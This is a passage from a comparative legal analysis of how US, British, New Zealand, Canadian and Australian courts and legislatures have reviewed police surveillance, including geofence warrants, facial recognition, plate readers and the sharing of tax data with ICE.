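The usual remedy for an unlawful search is to exclude what the police found, but Chatrie will probably not get that remedy. Since *United States v. Leon* (1984), courts have admitted evidence if officers reasonably relied on a magistrate's warrant, even one that later proves invalid. The UNC School of Government says this good-faith exception will almost certainly apply to Chatrie. In a 2024 Mississippi case, the Fifth Circuit held geofence warrants unconstitutional but still let prosecutors use the evidence.

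The exception makes sense if excluding evidence is meant to deter police misconduct, since an officer who followed a magistrate's order has done nothing that needs deterring. But it means that the first defendants to challenge a new tool often stay in prison even if they are right. Defendants have less reason to bring these challenges, so courts have fewer chances to set a rule.

Excluding evidence also protects only people who are put on trial. Google gave police the positions of 18 users besides Chatrie, and those people had no trial at which to object. Exclusion does not help people whom officials watch in order to intimidate or deport them. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that the rule generally does not apply in deportation hearings, which are civil proceedings. The rule also gives no protection against officers who do not need admissible evidence. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking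 Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, mentions numerous reports of police officers using licence-plate readers, roadside cameras that log every passing vehicle, to stalk women.

People can sue instead, but they face serious obstacles. State and local officers owe damages only if they broke clearly established law, which seldom exists for a new tool, and the Supreme Court has nearly closed off constitutional damages claims against federal officers. To get a court order stopping a programme, people must show standing, which is especially hard when the programme is secret. Surveillance conducted openly is easier to challenge. The Institute for Justice (2025), a law firm that campaigns for individual liberties, sued the city of Norfolk, Virginia, over more than 170 plate readers without waiting for a prosecution, and a judge let the case proceed.

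### From the camera to the arrest

These rules only partly protect the woman whom police film at a protest march. At the collection stage, *Chatrie* helps her, because officers now need a warrant before they make a company list the phones at the march. But police can usually film her from a van without a warrant, because people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in what they do in plain view on a street.

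Judges have begun to doubt that principle where many cameras feed one database. Tokson reports recent federal and state rulings against warrantless use of plate readers. Norfolk won in the trial court, but the appeal is now before the Fourth Circuit, which will have to consider *Chatrie*, as WV MetroNews' *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (2026) notes. If the rulings against plate readers survive, they will extend the Fourth Amendment somewhat beyond the collection of data, since police use these networks largely by searching stored records of drivers' movements.

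Protection is much weaker at the linking stage. Once police lawfully have the woman's picture, comparing it with driving-licence photographs and looking up her address, car and arrest record are generally not new searches. American law has no general counterpart to the German principle that using data for a new purpose is a new intrusion that needs its own justification. Some judges have moved in that direction. In a decision made public in January 2025, a federal judge in New York held that the FBI had needed a warrant to look for a US resident's messages among communications it had already collected for foreign intelligence. The judge still refused to exclude the evidence, again because of good faith.

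The Fourth Amendment does not prevent software from ranking the woman as a likely organiser either. Judges examine the ranking only if an officer acts on it, since a brief stop requires reasonable suspicion and an arrest requires probable cause. These requirements can be a useful check. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after software wrongly matched his licence photograph to a shoplifter. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone. But the rules on stops and arrests do not cover a tax audit or the loss of a benefit.

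### Tax addresses for immigration enforcement

Because there is so little constitutional law on linking, protection depends mainly on statutes. The strictest covers tax records. Congress passed it in 1976, after the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of tax information under President Nixon. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may give another agency a taxpayer's address for a criminal investigation unrelated to tax only under certain conditions, one of which is that the agency must first supply an address for that person.

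In 2025 the IRS agreed to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find people to deport. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) reports that ICE asked for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people. The IRS accepted a request if the address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, whether or not it was a real postcode. The IRS had handed over 47,289 records by the time a judge blocked the procedure in November 2025.

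Two lawsuits over the scheme reached the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and had opposite outcomes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement*, one concerned the agreement itself and the other the procedure for processing requests. In February 2026 the court refused to block the agreement. It held that the statute clearly lets the IRS disclose an address on a valid request, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *D. C. Circuit Review*. In September it upheld the order against the procedure, which in Judge Cornelia Pillard's words "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review".

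The two results are consistent because the agencies had promised on paper to obey the statute but had not obeyed it in practice. Judge Patricia Millett, who joined the February opinion and also sat on the second case, told the government's lawyer that an IRS declaration was the "rubber meets the road document" that proved the policy existed, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court*. Bloomberg Law's *U.S. District Court Finds IRS Violated Confidentiality Laws by Sharing Taxpayer Addresses* (2026) reports that the IRS admitted releasing addresses without checking whether ICE's requests met the legal conditions. The trial judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, counted about 42,000 violations (Farrell (2026), in *IRS Broke Law 42K Times By Giving Info To ICE, Judge Says*).

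A judge in Massachusetts issued a separate injunction in February 2026. The judge found that ICE was not "organizationally capable" of keeping data for criminal cases apart from data for civil deportations, according to Thomson Reuters' *Gov Urges 1st Circuit to Lift Block on IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. The government has appealed.

This is probably the strongest American check on data linking so far, and no judge had to find that a Fourth Amendment search had occurred. It worked because Congress had written precise conditions half a century earlier and the IRS visibly ignored them. When the administration complained that the order hindered law enforcement, Pillard called this "a gripe with Congress, not the court". Congress could remove the conditions by ordinary statute. The order also came too late to keep the first 47,289 records from ICE.

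### Other federal databases

Most federal records have looser protection under the Privacy Act of 1974. It bars agencies from disclosing a person's records without consent, with many exceptions. One allows any "routine use" that the agency has announced in advance and that is compatible with the reason it collected the data. The act protects only citizens and permanent residents, which excludes most of the people ICE is looking for. People can recover damages only if the violation was intentional or wilful and caused them a financial loss.

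In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another. Lawsuits against the resulting projects had mixed results. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team set up by the president, use Social Security records while a lawsuit over its access continued, although a lower court had restricted that access. Challengers had somewhat more success in cases about benefit data. In August 2025 a federal judge in California barred immigration authorities from using data on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, from the states that had sued. In December the judge allowed them to use basic details such as addresses, ruling that Congress had authorised this, but kept the rest off limits for the time being. In October 2025 another California judge stopped the Department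 of Agriculture from punishing states that refused to hand over food aid recipients' records.

These orders were provisional, and most depended on whether an agency had followed its statute or explained a change of policy. An agency can often fix such defects by issuing a better notice or a fuller explanation, which gives the merger a legal basis without really narrowing it. No American court has considered, as the German court did, how revealing the combined data would be and what suspicion should justify searching it.

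### Buying data

An agency can also avoid the warrant requirement by buying data. Data brokers collect location records from phone apps and sell them, including to federal agencies. Agency lawyers have argued that *Carpenter* covers only data that the state compels a company to hand over, so it does not apply to data that anyone can buy.

*Chatrie* does not mention purchases, and its wording could be read to include or exclude them. Early in the opinion, Kagan wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" location records, which suggests compulsion. The holding at the end covers police who "access" the records, which would include buying them. Under Gorsuch's approach, the answer might depend on whether the user's contract allowed the company to sell the records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the Institute for Justice think the ruling could limit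 purchases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Flock off*, but the Supreme Court has not yet decided the question.

In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have barred agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate did not vote on it. In 2025 Montana became the first state to restrict such purchases by its own authorities.

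### The case for deciding case by case

Supporters of the American method can point out that judges rule on known facts. In *Chatrie* the justices knew what the police had asked for, how many people each step affected and where the search led. A court that rules on everything a statute's words might permit, as the German court did, may forbid something harmless. Alito thought even *Chatrie* went too far in this direction. He reminded his colleagues of their earlier advice not to "embarrass the future" when judging new technologies.

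The American method also covers practices that no statute authorises. Hesse and Bavaria both ran Palantir's software before their parliaments had passed a law allowing it, when there was no statute to complain against. An American defendant can challenge whatever tool produced the evidence, provided the prosecution discloses the tool. The Fourth Amendment, where it applies, can also be stricter. It normally requires a magistrate's approval, whereas the interim conditions for Hesse only required an officer to justify each analysis in writing.

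The main weakness of reviewing surveillance through prosecutions is that police decide which cases reach court. A force that never prosecutes on the basis of a tool may never have to defend it. Reviewing a statute avoids that problem, and American judges can do it. In *Berger v. New York* (1967) the Supreme Court struck down a state eavesdropping law, and in 1968 Congress responded with a wiretapping statute that requires a judge's order and limits what officers may record. That statute narrowed the power and is still in force. But police have often adopted face matching and plate readers under their general powers, so there may be no statute for a court to strike down. Delay is a weaker objection, because reviewing a statute can also be slow. Seven years passed between the robbery and the ruling in *Chatrie*, and Hesse's 2018 statute stood for almost five years.

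Federalism adds another protection, because the Constitution sets only a minimum and states and cities can restrict surveillance further. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020, and Vermont and Maine have restricted it statewide. Tokson counts more than 80 cities that have cancelled or declined to renew contracts for plate readers, though defenders of the cameras cite studies in which they reduced car theft. Elected councils made many of these decisions, which are among the clearest cases of a democracy stopping a surveillance tool outright.

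Local limits are also easy to evade or repeal. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked neighbouring forces to run face searches for them. Virginia effectively barred local police from using facial recognition in 2021 and let them use it again a year later, and New Orleans relaxed its ban in 2022. City rules also do not bind federal agencies, so a council that takes down its own cameras still has no say over what ICE does with a resident's tax address.

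## Reviewing officials under a charter that Parliament can override: the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Canada

American judges stopped the IRS from sharing taxpayers' addresses in bulk because the agency had broken an ordinary statute, which Congress could repeal. In the United Kingdom and New Zealand, the rights charter is itself an ordinary statute. Judges there have still ruled against the police over face matching, hidden cameras and a roadside photograph. After each ruling, the police or parliament wrote new rules. The charters' effect depends on whether those rules spared anyone the police would previously have watched.

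### Interpreting, declaring and reviewing

A judge who thinks a statute conflicts with a right in the charter first looks for another way to read the statute. British judges are willing to stretch the wording considerably. In *Ghaidan v Godin-Mendoza* (2004), a housing statute protected a tenant's surviving partner if the couple had lived as husband and wife. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, read this to include same-sex partners, which Parliament had not intended when it passed the act.

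New Zealand's judges are more cautious. In *R v Hansen* (2007), a statute required courts to presume that anyone holding more than a set amount of a drug meant to supply it, unless they proved otherwise. Most of the Supreme Court's judges thought this an unjustified limit on the presumption of innocence. They could find no other tenable reading, so section 4 of the Bill of Rights Act required them to apply the statute, and the conviction stood.

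British courts have made more than 40 declarations of incompatibility since 2000, in cases where they could not interpret a law compatibly with protected rights. Ministers or Parliament have changed the law after nearly all of the declarations that survived appeal. New Zealand's record is shorter and weaker. Its Supreme Court confirmed only in 2018 that judges could make such declarations, in a case about a ban on voting by prisoners. Parliament relaxed the ban in 2020, but in 2025 the government introduced a bill to restore it.

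Neither tool matters when police act without a specific statute. Judges then review the officials directly, and can rule the practice unlawful, award damages or, in a criminal trial, exclude the evidence. The leading police camera cases in both countries are of this kind. No act of parliament restricted the judges, so the limits of the charter showed only in what happened after the rulings.

### Why let parliament have the last word?

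Stephen Gardbaum, a constitutional scholar at UCLA, defends this arrangement in *The New Commonwealth Model of Constitutionalism* (2013). Countries once seemed to have to give either parliaments or courts the final say on rights. A parliament can overlook people with few votes, or discount their interests when an election is near. A court with the final say settles questions on which reasonable people disagree, and voters can hardly correct it. Gardbaum's model uses both institutions. Ministers and legislators must consider rights before a bill passes, judges test the law against real cases, and the legislature can then disagree with the judges by ordinary vote.

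Mark Tushnet of Harvard, whose *Weak Courts, Strong Rights* (2008) popularised the term "weak-form review", puts more weight on speed. Where courts have the last word, people who think a ruling mistaken must amend the constitution or wait for new judges. Under weak-form review they can respond within months, and the judges can then reply. Tushnet also doubted whether weak-form review is stable, since a parliament might always obey the courts or never do so, leaving either its override or the judges' view with little meaning.

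The model has a practical advantage for surveillance because legislators are better than judges at writing rules on how long police keep a picture or who belongs on a watchlist. But it relies on legislators taking the losing side's interests seriously. Most people whose faces a camera scans never learn of it and suffer no obvious harm, so they put little pressure on politicians, while the police can point to specific arrests to make their case.

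### Bridges: the missing criteria

In December 2017 South Wales Police used live facial recognition in a Cardiff shopping street, and in March 2018 they used it at a protest outside an arms fair. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was at both places and sued. His case established the framework for British law on police use of the technology, as Holgate and Farbey (2026) explain in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the later judgment on its use in London.

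The first court held that the cameras interfered with private life under Article 8 of the European Convention because the software converted faces into unique biometric data, even though it discarded unmatched faces almost at once. Taking a photograph in a public street would not have been an interference. The court also held that the police needed no new statute, because their common law duty to prevent and detect crime lets them take and use images. Only physically intrusive methods, such as entering a home or taking a DNA swab, need specific legislation. Neither side disputed that point on appeal.

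The Court of Appeal ruled for Bridges in August 2020, finding that the rules on police use of live facial recognition were inadequate. Article 8 requires any interference to be "in accordance with the law", which means the rules must be published and clear enough that the use of the power does not depend on the will of whoever applies it. The more intrusive the measure, the more precise the rules must be. The judges considered live facial recognition more intrusive than the police intelligence notes in one earlier case, but less intrusive than the stored DNA in another.

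One of South Wales Police's watchlist categories covered anyone about whom police wanted intelligence, which could be almost anybody, and no document gave criteria for where the cameras could go. The court also found that the force had not properly assessed the risks to personal data or done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

Bridges lost on proportionality. The court thought the effect on someone who was not on the list and was not stopped was negligible, and that it did not become weightier just because thousands of others were affected in the same way. It called this a matter of judgment, "not multiplication". The German court, by contrast, treats a measure as more severe when it affects more unsuspected people.

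Bridges's lawyers argued that police should need a reasonable suspicion that a wanted person was at the location, should use the cameras only in places such as airports and large gatherings, and should look only for serious criminals. Neither court considered these firmer limits necessary. A police force could cure the remaining defects by writing a better policy. The chief constable of South Wales said the force could work with the judgment and did not appeal.

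### London's policy of 2024

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, first used live facial recognition in 2016 and began using it regularly in January 2020. On 23 February 2024, its cameras near London Bridge flagged Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer who works with young people in areas affected by violence. The software had matched him with his brother, who was on bail for allegedly inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson. The officers doubted the match but made Thompson prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, they held him for over 20 minutes and checked him for scars and tattoos.

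Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the group's director, sued in May 2024. The force asked for a pause while it reviewed its policy, accepting that parts of it might look more permissive than intended. It published a new policy in September and later paid Thompson a settlement. The claimants then challenged the new policy.

Under that version, police may use the cameras only to look for people at a crime or missing-person "hotspot", to protect critical infrastructure or a public event that faces a likely threat, or to search a place where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. To identify crime hotspots, the force divides London into hexagons 400 metres across. It scores each one on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they occurred, then adjusts the score for neighbouring hexagons. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate, or the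 rate at which crime is rising there, is in the top quarter for the local command area.

Because this threshold is relative, a quarter of the hexagons in every command area qualify on their crime rate alone, however safe the area is. The quarter where crime is rising fastest also qualifies, so the total could approach half. Officers may also rely on "operational experience" when deciding what counts.

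The watchlist rules are longer but still allow large lists. Police may add people suspected of the types of offence common at the hotspot, which range from terrorism to theft and immigration offences. They may also add anyone suspected of a serious crime or wanted by the courts, even with no link to the hotspot. Watchlists in 2023 and 2024 held about 10,000 to 17,000 names.

### What the High Court decided in April 2026

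On 21 April 2026 Lord Justice Holgate and Mrs Justice Farbey dismissed the claim. They found that the rules on why and where the cameras could be used, and whom they could target, together prevented an officer from deploying them on a whim. A senior officer must also find each deployment proportionate, taking into account nearby clinics and schools and the risk of deterring lawful protest. The judges took "operational experience" to mean the force's collective knowledge of policing London rather than one officer's hunch.

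The claimants submitted reports by Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, who had modelled how much of London the hotspot criteria covered. Big Brother Watch says the results show that police could deploy across the vast majority of the city. The judges refused to admit the reports because they considered the reach of the cameras irrelevant to whether the rules were clear. They also considered it significant that the claimants, unlike Bridges, named no specific safeguard that the policy lacked.

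The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. *Bridges* bound the judges on that point, so the claimants may have thought the argument hopeless below the Supreme Court. They accepted that the police had the power to use the cameras, and did not challenge their use at major events. They also brought no claim under the equality duty, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026). That is surprising, because the case was brought by a Black man whom the software had misidentified. They did raise the risk that cameras would be concentrated in areas where ethnic minorities live, but so briefly that the judges called the point "no more than faintly asserted".

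The choice matters because clear rules can authorise extensive surveillance. The judges relied on earlier cases that distinguish a vague discretion, which may fail the test of legality, from a rule requiring action in every case, which can raise problems only of proportionality. On the question argued here, a published rule putting a camera at every station might fare better than a loose permission to use one occasionally.

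In a post on the legal blog Inforrm, William Page of Birmingham Law School lists other matters that the case left undecided. The force seemed to have used identical watchlists in different places, but the judges treated that as a question about how officers applied the policy. They also declined to consider permanent cameras, which the force had recently installed in Croydon, because predicting their effects would be speculation. The force later planned to put permanent cameras on Oxford Street, London's busiest shopping street, that December (Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026)).

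Thompson announced that he would seek to appeal. The Court of Appeal had apparently not ruled by early December.

### Did the British charter narrow the power?

The 2024 policy narrowed the watchlists somewhat. Big Brother Watch reports that it removed broad categories covering victims, people at risk of harm and associates of people already on the list. The lawsuit may not be the only cause, because the force decided on 14 March 2024 to review its policy, ten weeks before the claimants filed their case. But that decision came three weeks after officers stopped Thompson, and *Bridges* had already established that every force's watchlist criteria needed to be definite.

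The charter did not reduce the number of people scanned. According to Big Brother Watch, cameras scanned 4.2 million faces in London in 2025. The Home Office's consultation paper of December 2025, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, credits the cameras with 962 arrests in London in the year to September 2025. The two periods only partly overlap, but the figures suggest more than 4,000 scans for each arrest.

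Police and ministers think that trade-off is worthwhile. The system deletes unmatched biometric data immediately and blurs unmatched faces on officers' screens, and a trained officer decides whether to approach someone. Those arrested include suspects in rapes and serious assaults. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that during a pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026, police made 173 arrests and recorded 10.5% less crime than a year earlier. This comparison cannot show how much of the fall the cameras caused. The arrests are harder to dismiss, and a court that had banned the cameras would have had to explain why the police should forgo those arrests.

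### The British government's bill

Although the police won, the government intends to legislate. It announced a Police Reform Bill in the King's Speech of May 2026, and digital rights groups sent the Home Office a list of what they considered the minimum protections (Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026)). On 4 November the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, promised a specific law on police facial recognition, a binding code of practice and independent testing for bias. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using a technology if it broke the rules.

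Under the proposed law, police could use facial recognition only when they believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". This resembles the first limit that Bridges sought. The courts did not hold that the charter required it, but ministers may concede it by statute. But the test is much weaker than reasonable suspicion, because with 15,000 names on a watchlist, an officer can honestly believe that one of them could be on Oxford Street on any Saturday.

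The plans lack the details that would settle the matter. William Webster, the official who oversees police use of biometrics and cameras, welcomed them but asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, and what would go into the act rather than the code (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026)). On 17 November Webster was still waiting for the government to lay the bill before Parliament. A week later a committee of MPs opened an inquiry into police technology, including facial recognition (Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026)).

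Use of the cameras is growing. The Home Office has spent £11 million to triple the number of vans available to forces in England and Wales. It has also defended plans to use live facial recognition in civil immigration enforcement, where the people sought need not be suspected of a crime, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). StopWatch's *Turning a spotlight on stop and search* argues that the government is only asking how to legalise what it is already expanding. Similarly, Germany's states bought Palantir's software before they legislated for it.

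A statute would also change what judges can do. In its full response to the consultation, published by the Home Office, the government promises "specific powers and obligations" for those who use the technology. Judges can still require each deployment to be proportionate if the act merely permits it, but not if the act clearly mandates it.

### A photograph at a New Zealand traffic stop

New Zealand's Supreme Court was stricter about a simpler technology. A police officer photographed Mahia Tamiefuna, a passenger in a stopped car, and put the picture in a police intelligence database. Police later used it as evidence in a robbery case. In *Tamiefuna v R*, decided on 16 April 2025, the court held that taking and keeping the picture in this way was an unreasonable search under section 21 of the Bill of Rights Act.

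In 2022 a joint inquiry by the Privacy Commissioner and the police complaints authority found that officers had routinely photographed members of the public, including young Māori, without a lawful reason. The police had treated a picture taken in a public place as something any citizen could take, but a citizen's picture does not go into a searchable file that detectives use to identify suspects. Like the German court in 2023, the New Zealand judges gave legal weight to what the state does with information after collecting it. The British courts had accepted that common law powers were enough for police to process millions of faces, provided the force published clear rules.

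The government responded to the judgment with a bill. Police Minister Mark Mitchell and the police argued that officers need to gather intelligence before they know which crime it will help to solve, and that the judgment had cast doubt on ordinary police work. The argument has some merit, since detectives cannot always say in advance why a record will matter. The Privacy Commissioner objected to the bill, and the parliamentary committee that examined it declined to add safeguards. The Policing Amendment Act 2026 received royal assent on 24 September 2026, about 17 months after the judgment.

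The act gives the police statutory authority to record people in public, including for intelligence. By the standard used for the German and American cases, it seems to provide a legal basis without really narrowing police powers. Passing it did at least require the government to defend the practice in Parliament, which the police had never had to do. But the next person police photograph at a roadside will have a weaker case than Tamiefuna had. Judges can still ask whether the officer stayed within the act, but if its words clearly cover the photograph, the most they can do is declare an inconsistency.

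New Zealand has been more restrained about live facial recognition, though its courts had little to do with that. After an expert review in 2021, the police said they would not use the technology until they better understood its effects. They can reverse that commitment without a vote in Parliament, and the pictures that officers are now allowed to collect would be useful to any face-matching system the police later adopted.

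### Hidden cameras and the reply of 2011

Parliament had responded to a Supreme Court ruling once before, with a different result. In 2006 and 2007, police investigating alleged military-style training camps hid cameras on Māori land in the Urewera ranges. In September 2011, the Supreme Court held in *Hamed v R* that the filming was unlawful because the police had trespassed and their search warrants did not authorise covert cameras. The court still admitted the evidence against the defendants who faced the most serious charge. Prosecutors dropped the charges against most of the others.

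The government said the ruling endangered other investigations and trials. Within weeks Parliament passed the Video Camera Surveillance (Temporary Measures) Act 2011, which made covert filming lawful again for six months and also covered past filming. By itself, the act undid most of the judgment's effect, though it did not rescue the *Hamed* prosecutions.

The lasting response was the Search and Surveillance Act 2012. Police now need a judge's warrant, which lasts at most 60 days, to enter private property and install a camera. They can get one only for offences punishable by at least seven years in prison, or for certain firearms offences. In some emergencies they may act without a warrant for up to 48 hours. The Act narrowed police powers, since police investigating a minor offence can no longer hide a camera in someone's home.

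*Hamed* probably sped up the reform rather than causing it. The Law Commission, an official law reform body, had proposed a surveillance warrant in 2007, and a bill was already before Parliament when the court ruled. In 2026 legislators seem to have had no such scheme ready to adopt. The 2012 act also did not regulate most filming in public places, so the police continued to rely on the common law for it until *Tamiefuna*.

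### Canada: an override that surveillance has not needed

Canadian judges can strike down surveillance statutes, and Parliament has usually rewritten them. In *R v Tse* (2012) the Supreme Court considered a power that let officers intercept calls without a judge's approval in emergencies. The court accepted the emergency exception but struck down the provision because nobody had to tell people that their calls had been intercepted. It gave Parliament a year to respond.

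Parliament named its act as a response to the decision. Police must now normally notify the person within 90 days, and governments must publish annual reports. These requirements are partly paperwork, but notice gives people something to challenge in court. The act also limited the power to a list of offences and to police officers. The old wording had covered others, such as mayors and prison guards. Parliament kept the emergency power and complied with the ruling, so it did not need the section 33 override.

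No legislature appears to have used section 33 specifically to protect a police search power, and the federal Parliament, which writes Canada's criminal law, has never used it. Quebec has nevertheless shielded search powers through broader uses of the override. In 1982 it applied the override to every provincial statute then in force. Its 2022 French-language law also uses the override as broadly as section 33 allows. That law lets language inspectors enter a business and examine documents and computer data without a warrant, and the override removes the Charter's protection against unreasonable searches from those inspections.

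The Supreme Court's November 2026 ruling on Quebec's secularism law makes such drafting legally safer. The remaining restraint is political. In the 2025 federal election, the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, promised to use the notwithstanding clause to lengthen prison terms for people who commit several murders, and he lost the election. A government that promised to use the clause for surveillance of terrorists' phones might do better with voters.

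So far, federal governments have tried to get more data while staying within the limits of the Charter. The Supreme Court held in *R v Spencer* (2014) that police generally need legal authority, such as a court order, to make an internet company name the customer behind an IP address, though it allowed the evidence to be used in that case. In *R v Bykovets* (2024) it held by five votes to four that the address itself is protected. Police chiefs say such rules slow down urgent investigations, including those into child abuse.

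In June 2025 the government replied with Bill C-2. It would have let police ask service providers, without a warrant, whether they served a particular person, and let judges order the release of subscriber details on reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than Canadian search warrants usually require. It would also have required companies to build the technical means for access. After privacy groups and opposition parties objected, ministers moved the border and immigration measures into a new bill, C-12, which left out these powers. In 2026 they introduced a separate bill on lawful access, the Canadian term for police access to communications data.

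## Scrutiny by Parliament without a bill of rights: Australia

In 1979 the English judge Sir Robert Megarry ruled that the police could tap a telephone because no law forbade it. James Malone, an antiques dealer on trial for handling stolen goods, had discovered that officers were listening to his calls. The home secretary had signed a warrant, but no statute provided for such warrants. Megarry held that the police did not need statutory authority, because the Post Office had made the recordings on its own equipment without trespassing on Malone's property, and English law contained no general right to privacy. He added that telephone tapping clearly needed legislation, which only Parliament could pass.

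Parliament did not regulate interception by statute until Malone won in Strasbourg. In August 1984 the European Court of Human Rights held that English law did not make clear enough when officials could intercept calls. The Interception of Communications Act 1985 mostly gave the existing practice a legal basis. It made unauthorised tapping a crime and listed the permitted purposes, such as preventing serious crime, but ministers kept the power to approve warrants and the ordinary courts had almost no role.

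Federal judges in Australia are still in roughly Megarry's position when a statute plainly permits an intrusion, and Australia has no equivalent of the European Court of Human Rights to push Parliament to act. Australians can complain to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, but its views do not bind the government.

### Statutes, warrants and committees

Australia's Parliament has legislated far more on surveillance than Britain's had in 1979. It restricted telephone tapping in 1960. The current interception act makes it an offence to intercept, without a warrant, a communication passing over a telecommunications system. The Surveillance Devices Act 2004 covers hidden microphones, trackers and remote access to computers, and another statute governs data retention. The Privacy Act 1988 controls how federal agencies handle personal data, with wide exceptions for law enforcement. In 2021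 the Information Commissioner found that the federal police had broken privacy rules by trying out Clearview AI, a face search tool built on photographs from the web, without first assessing the risks.

Judges interpret these powers strictly. In *Coco v The Queen* (1994) the police had a judge's approval to use a listening device. The High Court, Australia's highest court, held that this did not let them enter private premises to install it, because the statute did not clearly authorise entry. A warrant must also be valid on its face. In June 2019 federal police searched the home of Annika Smethurst, a journalist who had reported on a proposal to let Australia's electronic spy agency monitor Australians. In 2020 the High Court unanimously held the warrant invalid because it misstated the offence. But it refused, by four votes to three, to order the police to destroy the data they had copied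 from her phone, mainly because she could not identify a legal right that keeping it would infringe.

Parliamentary committees are supposed to catch bad powers before they become law. Since 2012 each bill has needed a statement on its compatibility with human rights, which a joint committee reviews, though Parliament can vote without waiting for that review. The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security has more influence over surveillance bills. A government member chairs it, government members hold the majority, and the prime minister vets its membership. Between 2005 and 2017 governments adopted nearly all its recommendations as amendments.

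The rights charters of Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory have had little effect on surveillance. In 2012 a Victorian tribunal let police keep footage of a woman at a protest outside a power station, although the state's charter protects privacy. Queensland's parliament has repeatedly overridden its charter to pass youth justice laws.

### When an ankle monitor is punishment

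Chapter III of the Australian Constitution gives federal judicial power only to courts. Punishing people is part of that power, so a minister cannot do it. The High Court has twice applied this rule against the same surveillance technology.

In November 2023 the court held that the government could not indefinitely detain non-citizens whom it had no real prospect of deporting. About 350 people left detention on special visas, according to The Point (2026). Parliament quickly created new visa conditions for them, including a curfew from 10pm to 6am and an ankle monitor. Anyone who broke either condition faced at least a year in prison.

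A stateless refugee from Eritrea, known in court as YBFZ, challenged the visa conditions imposing a curfew and electronic monitoring. Five of the seven High Court judges agreed in November 2024 that the conditions were punishments, as the Human Rights Law Centre's *Summary* (2024) explains. The monitor was bulky, needed charging for at least 90 minutes twice a day, and made its wearer look like a dangerous criminal. A narrow aim of protecting the public might have justified the monitor, but the regulation aimed to protect everyone from any harm.

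The government then rewrote the rule to require the minister to find it more likely than not that the person posed a substantial risk of causing serious harm by committing a serious offence. But the minister still had no duty to hear the person first, and the conditions still ran for a fixed 12 months. In March 2026 a majority of the High Court of Australia held the new version invalid too, in *EGH19 v Commonwealth of Australia* (2026). The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, replied that the government had an agreement with Nauru because people with cancelled visas were best out of the country, the Shepparton News reported.

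On the outcome scale, the monitors count as stopped, which few courts have achieved against any surveillance technology. But the rule is narrow and mainly concerns who imposes the monitor. In 2007 the High Court upheld control orders, which restrict terrorism suspects' movements without a conviction, because judges made them. The rule also depends on the device's effect on the wearer's body and freedom, so the argument about punishment would probably have failed if the government had secretly tracked the same people through their phones.

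### The committee that sent back a face-matching bill

In October 2017 the federal, state and territory governments agreed to link their collections of identity photographs. A national database would hold driving-licence pictures, and a central hub would pass requests between agencies. The federal government introduced a bill in February 2018. It lapsed at the next election, and the government reintroduced it unchanged in July 2019.

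The most contentious part was a one-to-many search, in which police could submit a picture of an unknown person, receive a small set of similar faces, and then look up the people shown. In *Identity-matching Services Bill 2019 and Australian Passports Amendment (Identity-matching Services) Bill 2019*, a briefing for members of Parliament, Petrie noted complaints that the bill allowed disclosure for an extremely wide range of purposes. The bill also left out safeguards that the governments had agreed on in 2017, such as limits on how much information a search could return.

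On 24 October 2019 the intelligence committee unanimously told the government to redraft the bill and send it back for another review. The committee reasoned that a citizen should be able to read a law and know what it authorises, according to iTnews' *Govt told to rewrite facial recognition bills*. Its chair, Andrew Hastie, was a member of the governing Liberal Party. In *Parliamentary Speech*, Hastie (2019) asked for strong safeguards in the statute itself, parliamentary oversight, annual reports, and detailed agreements binding every agency that used the system.

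Mark Dreyfus, a Labor member of the committee, pointed out more bluntly that the bill would not have stopped police from identifying people in a crowd at a lawful protest (Dreyfus 2019, in *PJCIS Report*). That same month, the home affairs minister had called for protesters to be photographed and publicly shamed. Dreyfus did not think the government planned mass surveillance, but argued that if it had no such plan, it should not object to a law against it.

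The committee could only advise, but the bill never came to a vote and lapsed in April 2022. This is the best case for parliamentary protection. The committee acted within three months, before the power could become law, and nobody had to prove standing or wait for an arrest. By contrast, the ruling that South Wales Police's policy was too vague came more than two and a half years after the force first scanned Ed Bridges's face.

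The committee did not stop the system itself, however. Government agencies had been matching faces one to one since 2016, to check that people were who they claimed to be. State police tried the one-to-many search three times between 2018 and 2021, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction* to a 2023 Senate inquiry. Several witnesses told the inquiry that the services seemed to be running without a legislative basis. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, said they rested on agreements to which the public was not a party (Parliament of Australia, *Key issues*).

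### From the 2019 bill to the 2023 Act

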